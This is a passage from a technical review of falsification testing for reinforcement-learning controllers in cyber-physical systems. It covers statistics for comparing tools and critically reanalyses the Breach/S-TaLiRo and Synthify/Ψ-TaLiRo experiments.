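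The method of calculating the confidence interval matters when a tool succeeds in all or none of its runs. Peltomäki and Porres used a method designed for survival curves, which gives an interval from 100% to 100% for ten successes in ten runs. The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, gives a lower limit below 100% for the same result.

Small samples also make it hard to tell two tools apart. With ten runs per tool, the difference between ten successes and five is significant under Fisher's exact test (p = 0.03), but the difference between ten and six is not (p = 0.09). A good chance of a significant result takes roughly 40 runs per tool when the true rates are 80% and 50%, and about 200 when they are 90% and 80%. These numbers are feasible when simulations are fast. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used 1,000 annealing runs in Ψ-TaLiRo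 to pick requirements with falsification rates between 55% and 90%, which leaves room for the rates to rise or fall.

For the TD3 cruise controller, 25 successes against 16 gives p = 0.025. But comparing four optimisers in pairs takes six tests per controller, and each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by six to give about 0.008, so the difference would no longer be significant.

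### The Mann–Whitney test and the Vargha–Delaney effect size

Fisher's test uses only success or failure, while the Mann–Whitney test also uses speed. The Mann–Whitney test ranks both tools' results together and checks whether one tool's results rank higher than chance would explain. Because it uses only the order of the results, failed runs can be ranked last, provided both tools had the same budget.

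The Vargha–Delaney effect size (Â₁₂) is the probability that a randomly chosen run of the first tool beats one of the second, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Suppose each tool is run five times. Tool A needs 20, 40, 60 and 80 simulations and fails once, while tool B needs 30, 90, 100, 200 and 250. A's fastest run beats all five of B's, its next three beat four each, and its failure beats none. That makes 17 wins in 25 pairs, so Â₁₂ = 0.68. The Mann–Whitney p-value is 0.42, so five runs each are far too few to establish an advantage of this size.

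The p-value shows whether chance could explain a difference, and the effect size shows how consistent the difference is. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the guide by Arcuri and Briand, which Shi and colleagues followed, recommends reporting both.

Neither the effect size nor the p-value measures how much better a tool is in practical terms. Shi and colleagues calculated a success rate from each batch of 50 runs and compared ten such rates per tool. On the oscillator, Ψ-TaLiRo averaged 99% and Synthify 100%. The effect size was 0.75, large by the usual convention, and the difference was significant (p = 0.014). On the quadcopter, the averages were again 99% and 100%, but the effect size was medium (0.65) and the difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

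In both cases Ψ-TaLiRo failed in five runs out of 500. The effect sizes imply that the failures fell in five different batches for the oscillator but in only three for the quadcopter. This chance difference in grouping led to the different conclusions. Fisher's test on all 500 runs per tool gives p = 0.06 for both systems. When each run either succeeds or fails, it is better to analyse the individual runs than batch percentages.

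### Why more seeds don't help with other controllers

Extra search runs give a more precise estimate of the falsification rate for one network, but they don't show how the tool would perform on another. In Song and colleagues' cruise control experiments, Nelder–Mead beat CMA-ES by 25 successes to 16 on the TD3 controller (Fisher's test, p = 0.025). On the SAC controller, with the same plant and requirement, CMA-ES won by nine successes to one (p = 0.012). Either result alone would support a confident claim about which optimiser is better, but the two claims contradict each other.

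To support a general claim, a study has to treat each controller as one observation. The simplest method is a sign test, which only counts the controllers on which each tool wins. If one tool wins on all five independently trained controllers, the two-sided p-value is 0.06, and if it wins on all six of six, the p-value is 0.03. Six controllers with 30 runs each are therefore better evidence for a general claim than one controller with 180 runs. If all six share a plant, the conclusion applies only to that plant.

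### Success against budget

A falsification rate measures performance at only one budget. Plotting the share of runs that have found a violation within b simulations against b shows performance at every budget up to the cap. The curves for different tools often cross, so which tool has the higher rate can depend on the budget.

The following invented example compares random sampling with a local search when 0.3% of inputs violate the requirement. The local search finds a violation within 100 simulations in 60% of runs and never finds one in the rest. In the third row, the local search restarts every 100 simulations.

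| Budget (simulations) | 100 | 300 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 26% | 59% | 99% |
| Local search | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Local search with restarts | 60% | 94% | Almost 100% |

Local search does better with a budget of 100, the two methods tie at 300, and random sampling does better at 1,500. A study that tested only one of these budgets would reach a conclusion that is right for that budget but not for the other two. The third row shows that local search does worse at large budgets because it lacks a restart rule, which a user could easily add.

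In real results, too, the leading tool can change as the budget grows. One ARCH-COMP 2026 requirement for the conventional transmission limits speed to 50 for the first eight seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. With fixed-format inputs, the published means and medians imply that at least five of ATheNA's ten runs had succeeded by 180 simulations, compared with at most four for random sampling. By 1,500, all ten random sampling runs had succeeded, compared with nine for ATheNA. Chance could produce either difference, so the reversal in the published ranking is not good evidence that the tools' relative ability changed. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues rank tools by falsification rate and use the mean only to break ties, so their rule would put random sampling first. With restarts at 1,500, the expected number of simulations is almost equal, at 460 for ATheNA and 472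 for random sampling.

Researchers have found the same effect in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that Klees and colleagues re-ran published fuzzing experiments and found that changing the timeout changed which tool performed best.

One long experiment can show the falsification rate at every smaller budget too. When Peltomäki and Porres cut OGAN's 1,500-simulation results off at 300, the falsification rates closely matched those from separate runs with a budget of 300. This doesn't work for an annealing search that plans its cooling around the budget, because at simulation 300 of 1,500 it will still be accepting many bad moves. An experimenter has to run that kind of search separately at each budget.

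If some runs end early, for instance because a simulator crashes, the simple share of successes is no longer a fair estimate. Peltomäki and Porres borrow the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical statistics, where it describes how long patients survive. The estimated share of runs still without a violation after t simulations is

Ŝ(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − dₜ/nₜ),

where nᵢ is the number of runs still searching just before simulation i and dᵢ is the number that succeed at it. A run that ends early drops out of later values of n without counting as a success or a failure. The estimate is reliable only if the reason for stopping has nothing to do with how close the run was to a violation.

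The log-rank test compares two such curves as a whole. Peltomäki and Porres used it to compare two ways of choosing OGAN's first inputs on the transmission's speed requirement. The success rates were 82% and 70% over 50 runs each. Fisher's test found no significant difference between them, but the log-rank test gave p = 0.014 because one version also tended to succeed sooner. The test is weak when the curves cross, since an early lead and a later deficit cancel out, so the plot is then more informative than a p-value.

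### What to report

The most useful thing a comparison can publish is a file with one line per run, giving the controller, requirement, seed, number of simulations, time, and whether the run succeeded. Readers can calculate every score in this section from it, including restart costs at caps the study's authors never considered. A paper should also contain:

- the falsification rate for each controller, with an exact 95% interval, from at least 30 runs;
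- a success-against-budget curve for each tool, and the median over all runs instead of the mean over successful ones;
- the time spent on the plant, the controller and the search, including any training or language-model calls, with the hardware used;
- any simulations or manual work that went into tuning a tool beforehand;
- the rule for restarting a search that has stalled;
- the number of controllers on which each tool did better, as well as any pooled average.

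The budget should be as large as the slowest system allows, since for most tools the curve already shows the results at smaller budgets. If time is short, cutting optimiser variants weakens the study less than cutting runs or controllers, and it leaves fewer comparisons to correct for in the statistical analysis.

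## Breach against S-TaLiRo on controllers for nine systems

Song and colleagues ran Breach and S-TaLiRo on the same RL controllers, with the same simulation limit and on the same type of machine. The experiment is now dated, since it used Breach 1.9.0 and S-TaLiRo 1.6.0 and the paper first appeared as a preprint in November 2021. The later comparison by Shi and colleagues doesn't update the experiment, because they tested Ψ-TaLiRo on other systems and left Breach out.

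Breach did better than S-TaLiRo on the RL controllers, but almost all of its lead comes from three networks on two of the nine plants. The paper omits the input settings needed to tell whether the tool or the set-up was responsible.

### The experiment

Song and colleagues ran each tool with two optimisers, which they chose based on results from the 2020 ARCH-COMP competition. Breach used Global Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES, and S-TaLiRo used simulated annealing and SOAR. All four searched for violations in 32 controllers, 23 trained with RL and nine conventional ones supplied with the models. Each optimiser ran 30 times on each controller, for a total of 3,840 runs of up to 300 simulations each.

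The target was always the "hard safety" requirement, which has the form "always, during this period, stay within this limit".

| System | Limit | Period checked (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Distance to the car ahead at least the safe distance | 0–50 |
| Lane keeping | At most 0.85 m from the lane's centre | 0–15 |
| Parking | At most 1 m from the planned path | 0–12 |
| Chemical reactor | Concentration error at most 0.5 | 25–30 |
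| Rocket landing | Position error at most 0.5 m | 14.8–15 |
| Fuel control | Air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of its reference | 0–30 |
| Wind turbine | Blade pitch angle at most 14.2 | 30–630 |
| Steam condenser | Pressure error at most 0.5 | 30–35 |
| Water tank | Level error at most 0.2 | 5–6, 11–12 and 17–18 |

None of these requirements mixes signals with different units, so the scale problem can't explain any difference between the tools. Some of the limits are lenient. The reactor has 25 seconds to settle before its requirement applies. In fuel control, Song and colleagues allow a 20% tolerance, at least 25 times looser than the 0.7% and 0.8% that Ernst and colleagues list for the competition's version. However, their requirement applies from the start, while the competition ignores the first 11 seconds.

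### Where the tools differed

The optimisers gave clearly mixed results on only five of the 23 RL controllers. The table shows how many of the 30 runs succeeded, with the mean number of simulations per successful run in brackets. It also includes the two conventional controllers for the same plants.

| Controller | Breach, Nelder–Mead | Breach, CMA-ES | S-TaLiRo, annealing | S-TaLiRo, SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
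| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 (144.0) | 0 | 1 (147.0) | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 (107.9) | 16 (30.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 (159.0) | 9 (98.9) | 1 (272.0) | 0 |
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 (187.7) | 16 (101.5) | 2 (148.0) | 0 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 (6.8) | 10 (28.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 30 (6.1) | 4 (61.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 (148.4) | 11 (157.4) |

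Breach and S-TaLiRo performed differently on only three RL controllers: the TD3 cruise controller and the PPO and A2C fuel controllers. On the SAC cruise controller, CMA-ES did better than the other three methods, but Breach's Nelder–Mead did no better than S-TaLiRo's annealing. On the DDPG cruise controller, Nelder–Mead and annealing each succeeded once.

Adding up the successes over all 32 controllers shows how little the rest contribute.

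| Controllers | Runs per optimiser | Breach, Nelder–Mead | Breach, CMA-ES | S-TaLiRo, annealing | S-TaLiRo, SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five RL controllers with mixed results | 150 | 87 | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| Three RL controllers for lane keeping | 90 | 90 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| Three RL controllers that failed at once | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Twelve RL controllers that never failed | 360 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
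| Nine conventional controllers | 270 | 171 | 149 | 158 | 170 |

On the RL controllers, Breach's two optimisers had 482 successes in total and S-TaLiRo's had 360. Three of the networks account for 115 of Breach's 122 extra successes. On the conventional controllers, S-TaLiRo was slightly ahead, with 328 successes to Breach's 320.

The difference on those three networks is far too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence about RL controllers in general. Breach won on all three, and a sign test on three wins out of three gives p = 0.25. Two of the three networks also control the same plant.

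For lane keeping, the methods can be compared only on speed, and the results instead favour S-TaLiRo, if they favour either tool. On the PPO controller, S-TaLiRo's SOAR needed 7.1 simulations on average, against 10.9 for Breach's Nelder–Mead. On the A2C controller they needed almost the same number, 5.2 and 5.0. On the SAC controller, both of S-TaLiRo's optimisers were faster than both of Breach's, with averages of 25.1 and 27.6 simulations against 54.0 and 44.4.

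Song and colleagues also ran the same four methods on 16 hybrids, each combining a conventional controller with a neural network trained by RL. S-TaLiRo also did better than Breach on one of these, a reactor hybrid that switched between its two controllers according to the state of the plant. S-TaLiRo falsified it in 21 of 60 runs and Breach in four (Fisher's test, p < 0.001).

### Does falsification fall short on RL controllers?

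Song and colleagues conclude that falsification "fails to handle several AI-enabled CPS" and that the field needs new testing methods designed for such systems. This conclusion rests partly on the 12 RL controllers that no method could falsify. But a search also finds no violation when the controller is safe, which seems the more likely explanation for many of the 12.

Ten of the 12 control the reactor, the wind turbine, the condenser or the water tank. On each of these plants, at least three of the four optimisers made the conventional controller violate its requirement in 20 or more of 30 runs, so both tools could produce inputs severe enough to cause violations. The contrast is sharpest for the condenser, where the conventional PID controller violated the requirement in the first simulation of all 120 runs and the three RL controllers did not violate it in any of their 360 runs. According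 to the paper, the networks do better on the condenser and the water tank because they give steadier commands, while the PID controllers oscillate and briefly overshoot the limit.

Overall, at least one method broke eight of the nine conventional controllers, but only 11 of the 23 RL controllers. On the project's web page *RQ2*, the researchers take the zero falsifications for the reactor as some proof of the RL controllers' performance. In the paper, they take the same kind of result as evidence that the tools are weak, but the result alone can't establish either conclusion.

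Cases where a method misses a violation that certainly exists would be better evidence for the paper's conclusion, and there are many. S-TaLiRo missed the violations in all 180 of its runs on the three networks where the tools' results differ. But the methods also missed known violations in conventional controllers. Breach found none in 60 runs on the fuel controller, CMA-ES found none in 30 runs on the wind turbine controller, and SOAR found none in 30 runs on the cruise controller.

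Among controllers that at least one method broke, 64% of runs succeeded on the 11 RL controllers and 68% on the eight conventional ones. Excluding controllers that failed in the first simulation of every run widens the gap to 50% against 63%. Neither gap is convincing evidence that falsification works less well on RL controllers, because the sample is small and several controllers share a plant. The experiment does show that some optimisers miss some violations, which was already true of conventional controllers.

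*RQ2* also suggests a mechanism, namely that neural controllers create more local minima and more points where robustness has no slope. This is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers didn't measure the robustness landscape of any controller. It also doesn't easily explain why one of the four methods needed only six or seven simulations on the PPO and A2C fuel controllers.

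### The no-free-lunch theorem

Song and colleagues observe that every method they tried failed completely on at least one controller that another method could falsify. They write that this "proves the famous no free lunch theorem in optimization".

An experiment can't prove a theorem, and David Wolpert and William Macready already published a mathematical proof of this one in 1997. The theorem concerns averages over all possible functions on a finite set of inputs. Suppose there are three possible inputs and each may or may not cause a violation, which gives eight possible systems. Whichever input a method tries first, it finds a violation in four of the eight. Whichever it tries next, it finds a violation in two of the remaining four. Averaged over all eight systems, no order of testing is better than another.

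Real control systems are a tiny and unusual subset of all possible functions. Similar inputs usually produce similar behaviour, and extreme inputs usually strain a controller more. A method that exploits these regularities can therefore be better on nearly every system an engineer will meet, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. At most, the results illustrate the idea that a method's success depends on the problem.

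Even the observation holds only when the conventional controllers are included. Nelder–Mead failed completely on only one breakable system, the conventional fuel controller. It broke all 11 RL controllers that any method broke, although on two of the cruise controllers it succeeded in only one of 30 runs. CMA-ES broke ten RL controllers, annealing eight and SOAR six.

### Two experiments that don't fit together

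Before the falsification runs, Song and colleagues simulated every controller on 100 random inputs and continued only with systems that passed this test. They probably applied this rule to whole plants rather than to each controller, because three of the controllers could hardly have passed individually.

The DDPG and TD3 parking controllers and the DDPG rocket controller failed in the first simulation of every run with every method. If S-TaLiRo's annealing began each run at a random input, 30 failures in 30 runs imply with 95% confidence that at least 88% of random inputs cause a violation.

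Applying the rule to whole plants still leaves a difficulty. The parking controllers rarely violated the limit in the random test. A network that is safe on most random inputs can't also fail on the first input of 120 consecutive runs, unless the two experiments used different inputs or settings.

The wind turbine's RL controllers often violated hard safety in the random test, yet no method found a violation in the 240 runs on the DDPG and PPO controllers. The random test may have counted more limits. Ernst and colleagues list four requirements for this turbine, covering the pitch angle, the generator torque, the rotor speed and how closely the pitch follows its command, but the falsification runs used only the pitch limit. The network also replaced only the torque controller, so a conventional PID controller still set the blade pitch. The lack of violations in these runs is therefore poor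 evidence of how safe the networks are or how well falsification works on them.

Running times also hint that settings varied. Each run on the DDPG parking controller consisted of a single simulation, which took 42 to 52 seconds in Breach and 113 to 116 seconds in S-TaLiRo. But all four methods took between 8.4 and 8.8 seconds per simulation on the conventional lane-keeping controller. The gap on the parking controller might be due to extra start-up time in S-TaLiRo or a different simulation setting.

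### Why Breach needed only seven simulations

The tools differed most strikingly on the PPO and A2C fuel controllers. Breach's Nelder–Mead found a violation in all 30 runs on each controller, after six or seven simulations on average. S-TaLiRo found none in its 120 runs, which had a combined budget of 36,000 simulations. Two explanations for this gap are plausible.

Breach's success may be due mostly to its starting points. In the 2020 competition, its Nelder–Mead search began by testing up to 64 corners of the search space. If Song and colleagues used similar settings, the local search contributed almost nothing to the result. The 30 successes on the PPO controller took about 204 simulations in total, so at least 28 must have come within the first 64 simulations of their runs. The same is true of the A2C controller.

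For example, if a violation requires three control values to be at particular limits, one corner in eight meets this requirement. A tool that tries corners in random order needs seven or eight simulations on average to find one, close to what Nelder–Mead needed here. A method that starts elsewhere would have to use robustness to find such a corner.

The CMA-ES results fit this explanation. CMA-ES belongs to the same tool and presumably used the same input format, but it has no corner phase, and it succeeded in only ten of 30 runs on one controller and four of 30 on the A2C controller. Corners may not be the whole explanation, though, because those four successes are still significantly more than S-TaLiRo's zero in 60 runs on that controller (p = 0.01). Optimisers within one tool can also differ completely, since Nelder–Mead found a violation in all 30 runs on the conventional wind turbine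 controller and CMA-ES found none.

**The tools may have searched different inputs.** Song and colleagues don't report how many control points each tool used or how it interpolated between them. In the 2020 competition, the two tools used different input formats for the same transmission. Breach used three throttle points and two brake points, held each value constant between points, and let the search change their timing. For most of the requirements, S-TaLiRo used seven throttle points and three brake points at fixed times, joined by smooth curves. If the formats differed in a similar way in Song and colleagues' comparison, Breach could test sudden pedal movements, while S-TaLiRo could test only gradual ones. Sudden movements are hard for a fuel controller because the airflow changes before the fuel supply can follow.

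Two further results favour this explanation. The first comes from a hybrid fuel controller that chooses at random each second between the conventional controller and the network. Nelder–Mead falsified it in 29 of 30 runs and CMA-ES in all 30, after an average of 87.4 and 61.0 simulations respectively. S-TaLiRo failed in all 60 runs. Starting from corners can't fully explain the difference here, because CMA-ES did so well without it.

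The second is the random test, in which only the conventional and DDPG fuel controllers had no violations. The PPO and A2C networks must therefore each have failed on at least one of 100 random inputs. If a network fails on even 0.1% of inputs, 9,000 independent random simulations would almost certainly include a failure. Annealing and SOAR each had up to 9,000 simulations per network and found no failures. Their inputs weren't independent, because both methods spend much of a run near points they have already tried. Even so, it is hard to see how they could miss so consistently if they were drawing from the same inputs as the random test.

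The tools' close agreement on the RL controllers for parking, rocket landing and lane keeping may also matter. For parking and the rocket, the tools search only over starting positions, and for lane keeping they search over the car's speed, starting offset and angle. Interpolation matters little or not at all in these searches. By contrast, all five RL controllers with mixed results have inputs that vary over time.

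The conventional fuel controller complicates both explanations. S-TaLiRo falsified it in 20 of 60 runs and Breach in none. So S-TaLiRo's inputs can't simply have been worse than Breach's, and may have included slow or repeated pedal movements that Breach's format couldn't produce. Alternatively, Breach may have used its first 100 simulations on corners and evenly spread points that didn't help on this controller, leaving too few for the local search.

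Corners also don't explain the results on the TD3 cruise controller. Nelder–Mead's 25 successes took 107.9 simulations on average, so at least five came after the 64th simulation. The local search may have contributed there, but the published averages don't show how much, or why S-TaLiRo found nothing.

Both explanations are still conjecture. Corners probably account for most of the difference between Breach's own two optimisers on the fuel networks, and different input formats probably account for at least part of S-TaLiRo's zeros. Much less would be uncertain if the experiment had included random search and corner sampling as baselines and used one input format for all the methods.

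### How to settle it

The released code should make it possible to find out. According to *Replication Package*, the project's guide to the code, each system has separate folders for Breach and S-TaLiRo, and each script saves the number of simulations, the time and the robustness for all 30 runs. Those figures would show exactly when each success came. The guide refers to scripts with the extension .p, which MATLAB uses for encoded files that it can run but people can't read. If the released scripts are in that format, an experimenter may have to work out the input settings by recording the signals each tool sends to the simulator.

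Two short tests on the PPO fuel controller would then distinguish between the explanations. The first is to check whether S-TaLiRo's control points and interpolation can reproduce an input with which Breach made the controller violate the requirement. The second is to simulate 64 corners of S-TaLiRo's search space, which would take a minute and a half at about 1.4 seconds per simulation. If any of those corners violate the requirement, S-TaLiRo's search space contained a violation that its optimisers missed. If none do, and S-TaLiRo's format can't reproduce Breach's input either, the 30–0 result is mainly due to a difference in input settings, which a user could change without switching tools.

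## Ψ-TaLiRo against a search that imitates the controller

In the other tool comparison on RL controllers, Shi and colleagues tested their tool, Synthify, against Ψ-TaLiRo on eight systems with DDPG controllers. Synthify found a violation in every run, while Ψ-TaLiRo did so in 54.5% of runs on average. Input formats are unlikely to explain the gap, because Synthify is built on Ψ-TaLiRo's code and both tools use simulated annealing over the same ranges of starting states with the same default settings. The main difference is that Synthify searches on an imitation of the neural network that takes less compute to run, and uses the network itself only to check what it finds.

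Shi and colleagues removed parts of Synthify and found that its higher success rate came from imitating the controller. But Ψ-TaLiRo may have done no better than random sampling would have, and its results on three of the systems are hard to explain by the search method alone.

### How Synthify works

Synthify first splits the requirement into parts. In the self-driving system, the car's angle to the road must stay within 90 degrees and its distance from the centre line within 2 metres, for 200 time steps. Each limit has two sides, which gives four sub-requirements. The search then has six steps:

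1. Write each command as a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, with the weights still unknown.
2. Fit the weights with an evolution strategy, a method that tries random changes and moves towards those that help. Each round tries 25 random changes and their opposites, and compares the resulting commands with the network's.
3. Pick a sub-requirement. With probability ε = 0.9 the choice is random, and otherwise it is the one with the lowest robustness so far.
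4. Simulate the plant with the copy in control, and use simulated annealing to lower the robustness of that sub-requirement.
5. When the copy causes a violation, simulate the same starting state with the real network. If the violation occurs again, report it and end the run.
6. If it doesn't, treat the find as a false alarm. Refit the weights from that starting state, in smaller steps, and continue the search.

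For the self-driving system, the copy is the single formula 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272, where η is the car's angle and d its distance from the centre line. It replaces a network with about 126,000 weights. An inaccurate copy can waste time or cause Synthify to miss a violation, but the check in step 5 should stop it from reporting a false violation.

The update in step 2 is

θ ← θ + (α/mσ) Σ NᵢRᵢ,

where θ holds the weights, Nᵢ is the i-th random change, m = 50 is the number of changes, and α = 0.05 and σ = 0.1 set the step size. Shi and colleagues define the score Rᵢ as the standardised distance between the copy's commands and the network's. With that sign the formula would push the copy away from the network, so the code presumably uses the negative distance.

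### The results

The success rates come from ten sets of 50 runs per system, with up to 100 annealing iterations per run. The violation counts come from separate ten-minute searches. Coverage is the share of sub-requirements for which the tool found at least one violation. The table gives only Ψ-TaLiRo's success rates because Synthify's was 100% on every system.

| System | Ψ-TaLiRo's success rate | Violations in 10 minutes (Ψ-TaLiRo / Synthify) | Coverage (Ψ-TaLiRo / Synthify) |
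|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 99.8% | 99.8 / 561.1 | 50.0% / 98.6% |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 82.4 / 177.1 | 75.0% / 100% |
| Oscillator | 99.0% | 90.1 / 470.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Self-driving | 96.2% | 59.9 / 150.9 | 50.0% / 100% |
| Four-car platoon | 42.0% | 5.7 / 626.6 | 7.1% / 76.4% |
| Pendulum | 0% | 0 / 23.9 | 0% / 25.0% |
| Lane keeping | 0% | 0 / 159.3 | 0% / 90.0% |
| Eight-car platoon | 0% | 0 / 472.0 | 0% / 81.0% |
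| Average | 54.5% | 42.2 / 330.2 | 35.3% / 83.9% |

Almost all of the gap in success comes from the last four systems. On the first four, Ψ-TaLiRo nearly always succeeded too, so the tools differ there mainly in speed and coverage. The three systems where Ψ-TaLiRo found nothing also lower its average coverage. On the other five, its coverage averages 56.4%, against 95.0% for Synthify.

Shi and colleagues report that Synthify completed 50 runs 5.6 times faster than Ψ-TaLiRo and found a single violation 12.8 times faster. Both figures are ratios of averages over those same five systems, and the four-car platoon dominates the averages. Without it, Synthify is about three times faster on either measure.

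### Which part of Synthify helps

The ablation, in which Shi and colleagues switched parts of Synthify off, separates its two main ideas. With Ψ-TaLiRo as the version that has neither, the results are:

| Version | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (Ψ-TaLiRo) | 54.5% | 35.3% |
| One sub-requirement at a time, on the real network | 51.7% | 53.1% |
| Copy of the controller, whole requirement | 100% | 46.0% |
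| Both (Synthify) | 100% | 83.9% |

Choosing sub-requirements did not improve the success rate, which depended entirely on the copy of the controller. High coverage required both the copy and the choice of sub-requirements. This is consistent with masking, in which a search on the whole requirement tends to find the same easy violation repeatedly. On the self-driving system, for example, Ψ-TaLiRo violated only the two angle limits.

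Without the refitting after false alarms, success fell to 87.5% and coverage to 71.4%. Each drop is 12.5 percentage points, which is what would happen if one of the eight systems fell from 100% to zero. That system is probably the quadcopter or self-driving, since both had full coverage and several false alarms. Most of the benefit of refitting may therefore come from a single system.

Shi and colleagues chose ε = 0.9 by trying eleven values on the same eight systems, whereas Ψ-TaLiRo ran with its default settings. The tuning probably made little difference, since coverage on the individual systems averages between 86% and 89% for ε of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The dip to 79% at 0.7 looks like noise from using only 50 runs per value.

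### How much time the network takes

The argument for using a fast copy of the network depends on how long the network takes to run. On the self-driving system, the network took 408.7 seconds over 50 runs, which was 78.8% of Ψ-TaLiRo's time. Even a copy that took no time to run would make the same simulations only 4.7 times faster. The measured speedup on this system was 3.0 times.

The gain of 18.1 on the four-car platoon must also have another cause, unless the network took more than 94% of the running time. Ψ-TaLiRo failed in 58% of its runs on this platoon, and each failed run used the whole budget, while Synthify could stop as soon as it succeeded.

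Synthify spent 5.2% of its time on the network, 4.3% on the copy and 66.3% on the plant. The method would therefore save much less time on a plant that is slow to simulate. If the self-driving plant took ten times as long to simulate, the network's share of the time under Ψ-TaLiRo would fall to about 35%, and even a copy that took no time to run could make the search at most 1.5 times faster.

Much of the time spent running the network may also be avoidable without a copy. If each annealing iteration is one simulation, 50 runs of 100 simulations with 200 steps each make at most a million calls to the network, so each call took at least 0.4 milliseconds. Multiplying by 126,000 weights should take a modern processor a small fraction of that. The rest is probably the overhead of calling a neural-network library for one observation at a time, which exporting the network to a faster format could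 reduce.

The tests with larger controllers support this suspicion. The larger self-driving network has about 14 times as many weights, yet Ψ-TaLiRo found slightly more violations with it in ten minutes (65.0) than with the smaller one (59.9). The larger network may fail more often, which would hide some slowing, but probably not a fourteenfold slowdown.

On these larger networks, Ψ-TaLiRo's success rates were 17.6% for the cart-pole (down from 99.8%), 0% for the pendulum and 100% for self-driving. Synthify again succeeded in every run. The drop on the cart-pole may mean that the larger network is harder to search, or just that it fails less often. Testing one network of each size isn't enough to tell which.

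### Would random sampling have done as well?

Shi and colleagues didn't run Ψ-TaLiRo's uniform random optimiser, citing two earlier studies as evidence that annealing works better. One of them, Song and colleagues' comparison, had no random baseline in its falsification runs.

The original tests of these systems allow a rough estimate of what random sampling would have achieved. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and colleagues counted failures in 1,000 random simulations. If the failure rates stayed the same, 100 random simulations per run would give these success rates:

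| System | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Estimated success of random sampling | Ψ-TaLiRo's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 371 | 100% | 99.0% |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 100% | 99.0% |
| Self-driving | 61 | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 98.3% | 0% |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 97.4% | 0% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 55.2% | 42.0% |

(The table omits the pendulum because the two studies used very different angle limits for it.)

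The estimate is crude because the later study used much shorter simulations and changed some of the requirements and networks. But a second count gives a similar figure for the four-car platoon. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024), a DDPG controller for that system failed in 7 of 1,000 random simulations, which implies about 50% success for random sampling.

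On five of the seven systems, Ψ-TaLiRo did roughly as well as blind sampling might have. This is expected with its default settings, because SciPy's annealing is still close to random after 100 simulations. Synthify's advantage over Ψ-TaLiRo is therefore weak evidence that Synthify would beat a well-tuned search on the real network.

### The three zeros

The cases where Ψ-TaLiRo found nothing are harder to explain. On the eight-car platoon, it found no violation in 500 runs, while Synthify found one in every run. Synthify had no false alarms on this system, so every starting state it found that caused a violation with the copy also caused one with the network. Violations should therefore be at least about as common with the network as with the copy, and a search that chose starting states at random should succeed at least about as often. Guidance from robustness would then have to explain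 the whole gap between 0% and 100%.

That much guidance seems unlikely if both tools used the SciPy routine. The eight-car platoon has 15 variables, so 100 simulations end in the fourth temperature step. Robustness for safe behaviour lies between 0 and 0.5 here, and at that temperature the routine accepts more than 99% of moves between safe starting states. Differences in robustness therefore barely affect the search, so a smoother landscape can hardly help it.

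The pendulum raises a similar doubt. Shi and colleagues set limits of 90 degrees and π/2 radians per second, the same as in an example from Zhu and colleagues, whose network never needed correcting in simulation. Shi and colleagues' later network has different layer sizes and may behave differently. Still, Synthify confirmed violations in every run of a search over only two variables, while Ψ-TaLiRo found none in 500 runs.

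One possible explanation for the zeros is that Ψ-TaLiRo searches in a different simulation from the one Synthify uses to check its finds. The ablation can't rule this out, because the version without a copy also searches on the network and may share the problem. This is conjecture, but Shi and colleagues released their code, so anyone can test it by replaying Synthify's confirmed starting states in Ψ-TaLiRo. Negative robustness would mean that the violations are real in both set-ups and Ψ-TaLiRo's search missed them, while positive robustness would mean that the zeros aren't evidence about the search.

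### Why a linear copy might be easier to search

If the zeros do reflect the search, speed can't explain them, because a faster controller doesn't raise the success rate for a fixed number of iterations. The copy would instead have to change the robustness landscape, and there is a mathematical reason to think it could.

Suppose the plant is linear too, with next state As + Bu for state s and command u. If the copy's command is u = Ks + b, the next state is (A + BK)s + Bb. Repeating this step gives the state at every later time as a linear function of the starting state plus a constant. Each margin, such as 2 − d, therefore has the same form. The robustness of an "always" requirement is the smallest of these margins over time, and the minimum of such functions is concave. Over a box of starting states, a concave function reaches its lowest value at a corner and has no isolated local minima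 in the interior where a search could get stuck.

A neural network bends this landscape and may add plateaus and dips. The argument holds only approximately for these benchmarks, though, because some of the plants are nonlinear and the self-driving system limits steering commands to ±10.

It also suggests a much simpler alternative to Synthify. If the network's worst starting states also lie near corners of the set of starting states, sampling those corners on the real network (only four for the pendulum) would find them without any copy.

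Three further tests would show whether smoothness is responsible:

- Compute robustness for the same few hundred starting states with the copy and with the network, and compare how often it is negative and how many separate dips it has.
- Replace the linear copy with increasingly accurate ones, such as small neural networks. If smoothness helps, success per simulation should fall as the copy takes on more of the network's bends.
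- Replace the copy with a constant command or with random weights. If Synthify still succeeds, imitation isn't what makes it work.

The last test matters because the copies are not very accurate. With commands rescaled from 0 to 1, their average error is 0.19, which Shi and colleagues consider small. A constant command of 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25 if the network's commands were evenly spread. The copies for the cart-pole and the oscillator have larger errors, at 0.31 and 0.40. Yet the oscillator's copy produced no false alarms, perhaps because violations on that system are so common that even an inaccurate copy can find real ones.

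### What the comparison leaves out

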